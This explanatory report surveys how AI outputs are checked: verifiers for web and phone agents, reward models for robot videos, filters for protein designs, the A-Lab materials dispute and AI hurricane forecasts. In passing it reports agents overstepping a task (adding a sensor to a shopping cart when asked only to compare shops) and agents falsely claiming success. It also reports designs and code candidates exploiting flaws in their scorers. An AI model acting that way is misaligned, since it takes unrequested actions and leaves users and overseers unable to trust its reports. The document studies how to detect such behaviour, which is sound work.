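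No rubric can list everything an agent shouldn't do, so the verifier makes a separate pass over the run to look for side effects. In one task, an agent asked to compare two shops' delivery times for a coolant sensor also put the sensor in the shopping cart. A verifier that read only the final answer would have missed this. Side effects almost always make the outcome a failure, but the verifier deducts only part of the process score, depending on how serious they are.

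### How well it agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on 140 runs that in-house experts had labelled. They also ran the two older judges with the same underlying model, GPT-5.2, to separate the effect of the design from that of the model. The table shows errors in judging the outcome.

| Verifier | Underlying model | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
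|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

Much of the fall in false acceptances came from the newer model, which cut the rate for WebVoyager's judge from 45% to 10%. But the newer model also made both older judges reject many more successful runs. The Universal Verifier's design avoided most of that increase, though it still rejected about a third of the successful runs. These figures may somewhat overstate its performance, because the developers used the same 140 runs to choose between designs.

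In a second test, outside annotators labelled 106 runs. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but this held only after the annotators had seen the verifier's verdicts. Before that, their kappa with the verifier was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators. Afterwards, it rose to 0.63. The share of successful runs that the verifier appeared to reject fell from 62% to 35%, and its false acceptance rate stayed at 4–5%.

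Annotators changed 34 labels, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. For example, one annotator had at first given credit to an agent that found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to a detailed argument, so the true level of agreement probably lies between the two figures. The published comparison with the older judges on these runs uses the later labels, which favours the Universal Verifier.

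The Universal Verifier's strictness greatly affects benchmark scores. WebVoyager's own judge passed 74.6% of the runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, while the Universal Verifier passed only 37.9%. If the verifier's error rates were the same as on the 140 runs, the true success rate would be about 55%, well below the first score and well above the second.

### An automated researcher builds the same verifier

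Rosset and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could have designed the verifier. A human expert had needed three weeks and 32 experiments to reach a kappa of about 0.7. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the general design principles and the verifier's code without its 2,000 lines of prompts. Its goal was to raise kappa without raising the false acceptance rate. Kappa levelled off at around 0.55 in about a day, or 5% of the expert's time. The researchers put this at 70% of the expert's quality, although 0.55 is closer to 80% of 0.7.

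The expert had made larger changes than Claude did. After the verifier failed many runs over trivial faults, the expert wrote a general rule that separated minor faults from critical ones. Claude mostly adjusted thresholds or reworded the rubric to fix individual cases. It did find further improvements when it started from the expert's finished version, but kappa varied from 0.64 to 0.71 between runs with identical prompts, so part of that gain may be luck.

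### Attested and asserted evidence

In *VeriCUA* (October 2026), Sun, Yu and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong present a verifier that gathers its own evidence. They divide that evidence into two kinds. Attested evidence is an observation of the state of the task, such as the contents of a file. Asserted evidence records what the agent intended or claimed, such as its final message.

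Suppose the task is to save a note that says "Call the plumber" on a phone. VeriCUA first looks at which apps the phone has and where they keep their data. It then writes two requirements, that a new note contains those words and that the app has saved it. Its checks might turn up the following:

| Evidence | Kind | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message "I saved the note" | Asserted | Nothing by itself, but it suggests what to check |
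| A screenshot from before the agent tapped "Save" | Asserted | The agent was about to save the note |
| A screenshot from afterwards, with the text visible | Attested, temporary | The words are on the screen |
| An entry in the app's database with the same text | Attested, lasting | The app has saved a note with those words |

On a live machine, VeriCUA gives each requirement one of three labels:

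- Met, if at least one piece of lasting, attested evidence supports it.
- Unmet, if at least two separate checks contradict it.
- Unknown, if the evidence meets neither condition.

VeriCUA passes the run if every mandatory requirement is met, fails it if any is unmet, and otherwise abstains. Here the database entry shows that both requirements are met. If the entry were missing, VeriCUA would fail the run only if a second check, such as a search of the phone's files, also found no note, because the app might store notes in more than one place. VeriCUA uses the folder only as a place to look for evidence, so the run still passes if the note is in an unexpected folder.

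### VeriCUA's results

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with two simpler verifiers. One was a judge that saw the instruction and the final screenshot. For the other, a model wrote a script for each task to inspect the machine. All three used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The tasks came from AndroidWorld (phone apps), OSWorld (desktop software) and ScienceBoard (scientific software). The table shows how many failed runs each verifier accepted.

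| Benchmark | Screenshot judge | Generated script | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

These figures count an abstention as a rejection. On that basis, VeriCUA rejected 29% of the successful runs on OSWorld, and the screenshot judge rejected 25%. When VeriCUA reached a verdict on OSWorld, it was right 89% of the time. Generated scripts sometimes looked for data in the wrong place because the model wrote them without first exploring the application.

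VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the runs in which an agent wrongly reported success. In one such run, the agent was asked to record a single video but recorded three. Both simpler verifiers accepted the run, even though the phone's media store listed all three videos. VeriCUA would probably miss a side effect unrelated to the request, such as a changed setting, because its developers told it not to add requirements that the task doesn't imply.

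These tests treated the verdicts of the benchmarks' own hand-written checkers as correct, but those checkers make mistakes too. By their verdicts, VeriCUA wrongly accepted 28 OSWorld runs, but in about 18 of these the official checker was wrong. Counting those 18 as successes would lower VeriCUA's false acceptance rate from 13.9% to about 5%. The screenshot judge's rate might also fall, since it may have accepted some of the same runs. As with answer keys, disagreements can expose such mistakes. VeriCUA disagreed with the benchmarks' checkers on 81 of 814 recorded runs, and another model, which saw neither verdict, agreed with VeriCUA on 51 of those 81.

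Much of VeriCUA's advantage comes from its access to the machine. On AndroidWorld, it could decide only 45% of runs from the screen alone, but 82% when it could also read files and databases, with no additional false acceptances. On 1,019 human-labeled recordings, where it had no machine to inspect, it was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model. The procedure helped more on the 284 hardest recordings, where VeriCUA was right 70.4% of the time and the single call 57.0%. A single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time on the full set and 69.7% on the hard recordings. For recordings, a better model may therefore help at least as much as a more elaborate procedure.

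A check on a live phone took about 97 seconds and 39,000 tokens, compared with 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens for the generated script. That is acceptable for selecting training data but slow for someone waiting for a result. When many agents will attempt the same task, a hand-written check is still sensible if someone has tested it on both successful and failed runs.

### Judging robots from video

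A robot that puts a cup on a shelf leaves no database entry, so most verifiers for robots use video of the attempt. For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to score attempts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). Most public robot videos show successes, so the team had to create examples of failure. They paired some videos with a different instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became an example of failing to put it on a shelf. They also cut videos short before the robot had finished.

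On 2,831 test videos, the larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average, slightly better than GPT-5 mini (0.69) and clearly better than GPT-5 (0.81). Lee and colleagues then used three kinds of reward to train a real robot arm. The table shows the arm's success rate over 20 trials of each task.

| Source of the reward | Placing a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
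| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, made some basic mistakes. It gave full marks to an attempt that left the drawer closed and to another in which the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, added comparisons between pairs of videos to the training, because it is hard to judge how much progress a failed attempt made but easy to say that a successful one was better. They also played parts of successful videos backwards to imitate a robot undoing its own work. On 100 attempts in new scenes, Robometer's F1 for detecting failures was 0.81, against 0.74 for the smaller RoboReward model. In one training experiment, a robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55%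 with RoboReward, which often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object.

Tests on a wider range of robots are less encouraging. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models, though not Robometer, on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing scores 50%. The larger RoboReward model reached 62%. The five models specially trained to detect robot failures all did worse than the general models they were built from.

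The models did well when the movement of an object showed whether the robot had succeeded. On assembly tasks, where success depends on contact between parts, none scored above 60%. The models tended to predict success when the evidence was unclear, and more reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the area that showed the outcome raised the best model's score by about two points.

A newer judge has the same problem with unfamiliar robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model that looks at ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on a type of robot it had trained on, but 78.2% in unfamiliar laboratories and setups. The model it was built from scored 79.4% there, so the additional training helped only with the familiar robot. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% on the familiar robot using only four frames.

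Chen also collected 200 videos that robot owners had shared online. In 65 of them, a person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. RoboJev was right on 93.3% of the other 135. In everyday use, a judge would also be given unclear videos, and it should abstain on them. It is hard to make RoboJev do this, because its probabilities were much less accurate in new settings, and a threshold for abstaining chosen on one robot may not suit another.

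### What cameras miss

Some failures are not visible on camera. Liang and colleagues point out that a video model has no direct information about contact forces or the stability of a grip, so it may miss a problem until the object slips. In *Seeing Touch from Motion* (2026), a robot that relied on cameras alone did not detect that it had failed to insert a light bulb properly. In *Visible Touch* (2026), a robot picking up a transparent tube noticed when it had missed and tried again, but only when it had touch sensors. Both robots were doing the tasks rather than judging them, but a verifier with the same camera images would lack the same information.

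Adding a camera doesn't always solve the problem. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) compares touch sensors with wrist cameras on three tasks that depend on contact. The robot succeeded more often when touch sensors replaced its wrist camera, and the difference was statistically significant on two of the tasks. The study covered only one robot and one type of sensor.

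Touch can be ambiguous too. As *CoTacWAM* (2026) explains, a plug meets resistance both when it slides correctly into a socket and when it hits the panel around it. A single force reading can't distinguish the two, so the system uses a small neural network to estimate from the recent history of forces and movements whether the attempt has failed. A verifier could use video to check that the plug is at the right socket and the force history to check that it has gone in. Sometimes it is simpler to test whether the device works. For example, if a lamp lights up, its bulb is making contact.

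## Checking scientific designs and predictions against experiment

A laboratory needs days or weeks to make and test a newly designed protein, and an AI system can propose thousands of designs in that time. Researchers therefore usually check designs in two stages. First, a computational filter scores every candidate and rejects most of them. Then the laboratory tests the rest.

The filter's scores are predictions about the physical world, so only experiments can show how often they are wrong. Testing the accepted designs gives the filter's precision, the fraction of those designs that work. Its false rejection rate is harder to measure because someone has to pay to make and test designs that the filter rejected.

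### Filtering protein designs

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, called the target. Researchers design proteins called binders to attach to a target, and filter the candidates with a structure predictor such as AlphaFold2. The predictor estimates the three-dimensional shape of one or more proteins from their chemical sequences and gives a confidence score for each part of the estimate. A design passes the filter if the predicted fit between the two proteins has a high confidence score.

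*ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits proposed for BindCraft, a widely used design program. Distances are in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre).

| What the predictor estimates | Accepted if |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the binder's own shape, from 0 to 1 | Above 0.8 |
| Confidence in how the two proteins fit together, from 0 to 1 | Above 0.5 |
| Likely error in the position of one protein relative to the other | Below 10.85 Å |
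| Change in the binder's shape when it attaches | Below 3.5 Å |

Before AI design methods, success rates for designing protein binders were generally below 1%, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association Revealed by De Novo SARS-CoV‑2*. In 2023, *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* reported that filtering designs with AlphaFold2 or a similar predictor raised the success rate nearly tenfold.

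Martin Pacesa and colleagues published BindCraft in *Nature* in 2025. In their first test, 7 of 9 designs bound to the target, as they recall in *Behind the Paper*. With only 9 designs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%. Across all the targets they tested, the share of designs that worked ranged from 10% to 100%, according to the review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*.

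*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) also found large differences between targets. Anthropic had its models design binders with open-source tools and rank 30 designs per target in each run. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs without knowing the rankings. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets. The table shows six of the 15 targets and, where the study reports it, the median score that three structure predictors gave the designs.

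| Target | Designs that bound | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 | Not given |
| VEGF-A | 54 of 90 | 0.72 |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 | 0.72 |
| BBF-14 | 3 of 90 | 0.68–0.70 |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 | 0.68–0.70 |
| MBP | 0 of 90 | 0.68–0.70 |

The scores barely predicted the poor results on the last three targets. VEGF-A and the Nipah protein had the same median score, although designs for one worked almost three times as often as designs for the other. Precision measured on one target is therefore a poor predictor of precision on another.

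### Designing against the judge

BindCraft uses AlphaFold2 to generate designs as well as to filter them. It starts from a random sequence and repeatedly changes it to raise AlphaFold2's confidence that the protein will bind. Every finished design therefore has a high score, whether it binds or only exploits an error in the predictor, much as AlphaEvolve's candidates exploited loose scoring code.

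*Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes two safeguards in BindCraft. A different model rewrites the parts of the binder that don't touch the target. Then a second version of AlphaFold2, trained only on single proteins, has to predict the same fit between binder and target. This is a real check because the search never adjusted the design to that version, but the two versions are closely related and could share mistakes.

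Shanehsazzadeh's results suggest how much worse a score becomes at ranking designs once designers have used it to select them. The measure was average precision, which is high when binders rank above non-binders. On a public collection of 3,532 tested designs, of which 11% bound, the three predictors together scored 0.66. On Claude's designs, which Claude had chosen with the same predictors, they scored 0.52, where a random order would have scored 0.31. Seven predictors that weren't used in the ranking did slightly better, at 0.57. Part of the drop occurs because designs that have all passed one filter have similar scores and are harder to rank. The study can't separate this effect from that of designs that scored well because of the predictors' errors.

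The least biased measurements come from designs that were not screened with AlphaFold before laboratory testing. Liu and colleagues used a large older set of such designs and kept the top 1% by each predictor's score. Different predictors found largely different binders, and few binders appeared on every predictor's list. Requiring several predictors to agree would therefore reject most of the designs that work. Accepting any design that at least one predictor ranks highly finds more of them but requires more laboratory tests.

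### Errors in the laboratory

Experimental results can be wrong too. Both laboratories in Shanehsazzadeh's study measured 1,235 of the designs, and their results agreed on 89% of them (kappa 0.71). In one disagreement, the first laboratory reported weak binding, but its signal had jumped immediately and stayed flat, whereas the signal from real binding rises in a curve. The second laboratory detected no binding, and the study counted the design as a failure. For a sixteenth target, the protein clumped together in both laboratories. The study excluded all 120 designs for that target, which amounts to an abstention.

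A positive result also shows only that the two proteins bind. Nobody determined the structure of any of these designs or tested whether they had a useful effect, such as blocking a virus.

### What 10,000 designs cost to check

Suppose 1% of 10,000 designs would bind, and each design costs $200 to test in a laboratory and $1 to run through the filter. The filter accepts 500 designs, and 10% of those bind. This tenfold improvement is like the one reported in 2023, but the other figures are invented.

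| | Test everything | Filter first |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested in the laboratory | 10,000 | 500 |
| Cost of filtering | None | $10,000 |
| Cost of laboratory tests | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Binders found | 100 | 50 |
| Cost per binder | $20,000 | $2,200 |

The filter cuts the total cost by about 95% but also discards half of the binders. This tradeoff is worthwhile for someone who needs only a few.

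However, finding out that the filter loses half the binders is expensive. The 9,500 rejected designs contain 50 binders, or about one in 190. Finding ten of them would require testing a random sample of about 1,900 designs, at a cost of $380,000, more than three times the cost of the whole filtered project. This is why public sets of unfiltered designs are so valuable, even when they are several years old.

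Since some targets yield no binders, it makes sense to test a small batch first. If 10% of the accepted designs bind, the chance that 30 of them all fail is about 4%. If all 30 fail, after $6,000 of testing, that is a strong reason to stop before paying for the other 470. A good ranking also reduces the number of tests needed. In Shanehsazzadeh's study, testing only the top five designs from each run would have found a binder for 13 of the 14 targets that had any.

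Laboratories can also screen thousands of designs at once by having yeast cells produce them, which costs far less per design. BindCraft's developers had used this method and found that designs that passed the screen often failed when made outside yeast. A cheap experiment like this is another filter, so laboratories need to measure its errors too.

### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that mixes powders, heats them and measures the result. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

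The computed filter was a database of compounds that calculations predict to be stable, meaning that no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. The experimental check was X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which gives each compound a characteristic pattern of peaks. The A-Lab read these patterns automatically:

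1. A neural network, trained on simulated patterns, identified the compounds in the sample. It ran in 100 slightly different versions, and the most common answer won.
2. A second program adjusted details such as the spacing of the atoms until the calculated pattern fitted the measured one as closely as possible.
3. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the lab moved on. Otherwise it tried another recipe, until it had none left.

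The lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so it simulated them from the database's structures, in which every element has its own fixed positions. In real crystals, two elements often share positions at random. Such a disordered crystal can produce nearly the same pattern as the predicted crystal but be a different material, possibly one that chemists have known for decades. The lab also used the automatic reading to decide when to stop, so a false acceptance ended the work on that compound.

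In 2024 Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds were new. According to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026), the critique held that about two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. Earlier papers had already reported most of the rest.

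Szymanski and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction*, which *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) dates to 2026. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found that X-rays alone were inconclusive for the other four. They now claim success for 36 of 57 compounds. They also said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

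The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success and Leeman and colleagues don't. The critics were largely right about the claim that made the paper famous, that the targets were new. In the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. The confirmation of the 36 is reasonable evidence that the automatic reading usually found what its developers meant it to find, although the same team confirmed them from the same X-ray data, with outside reviewers checking the work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends that future projects confirm each compound with a second, independent kind of measurement.

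Di Gianluca and colleagues then applied the stricter definition in their own test, trying to make 34 compounds that databases list as stable or nearly stable. Only three formed in a predicted, ordered structure and were new to science. Ten others formed as apparently disordered versions. For two of those ten, the only question was how iron and cobalt were arranged, and the peaks that would show this are at most 0.04% as strong as the main peak. The ordered and disordered patterns fitted equally well, so careful automated analysis should give no verdict in these two cases.

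As with proteins, success varies widely with the choice of targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a single well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15. Part of the problem is that the databases used to filter targets disagree about which compounds are stable. Of the 31 targets in their own study that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

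They also looked for a better filter. Eleven of the 34 compounds had a low predicted chance of disorder, were stable in one database, and had a structure that wouldn't shake itself apart in a simulation. Eight of the eleven formed in an ordered structure, counting known compounds and structures slightly different from the predicted one, and none of the other 23 did. The rule is promising, but the researchers found it after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new compounds.

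### Forecasts that the weather checks within days

A hurricane forecast is also a prediction about the physical world, but it is quick and easy to check. Five days after a five-day forecast, anyone can measure how far the storm is from its predicted position. By contrast, the diet in Wei's essay would take years to test.

The US National Hurricane Center tested Google DeepMind's hurricane model on past storms, then used it alongside other models during the 2025 season. Its track forecasts were the most accurate that season, ahead of the centre's own, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). After these tests, the centre added the model in 2026 to some of the blended forecasts its staff rely on, The Straits Times reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*.

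Google DeepMind's hurricane model led again in 2026. Up to 6 September, its track forecasts beat the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by as much as 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its forecasts of storm strength only matched the center's. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, calculated the scores. He also co-wrote Google DeepMind's research paper on the model, which *WeatherNext* (2026) summarises. His connection to the model matters less here than it would in a laboratory study, because the forecasts were fixed before the storms moved and other people can repeat the calculation.

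Repeated tests matter as much as fast ones. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted Louisiana. One such success could be luck, and the centre warns against judging models by single storms. Luck is a much less likely explanation for two seasons of good results. A model that runs every few hours produces dozens of forecasts for a long-lived storm, but their errors are related, so the number of storms is a better measure of the strength of the evidence than the number of forecasts.

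Forecasters told KJZZ that they don't know why the model is right. They can still rely on it, because they have checked so many of its results. A protein filter tested on only 15 targets has too short a record to be relied on in the same way.

Quick checks also expose faults early enough to fix them. The European weather centre's AI model underestimated the strength of storms so badly that its forecasts were worse than simple historical averages. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third when they tried it on the previous year's storms. The correction still has to be tested on forecasts made before the storms occur.

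Even here, the score doesn't measure how consistent a forecast is from one run to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track forecasts had the lowest average error, but they swung back and forth between runs while the official forecast moved steadily east. People deciding whether to evacuate need a forecast that doesn't reverse every six hours, and the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for this. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner than DeepMind's. A centre choosing between models should therefore score how much each model's forecasts change between runs, as well as how far they miss.
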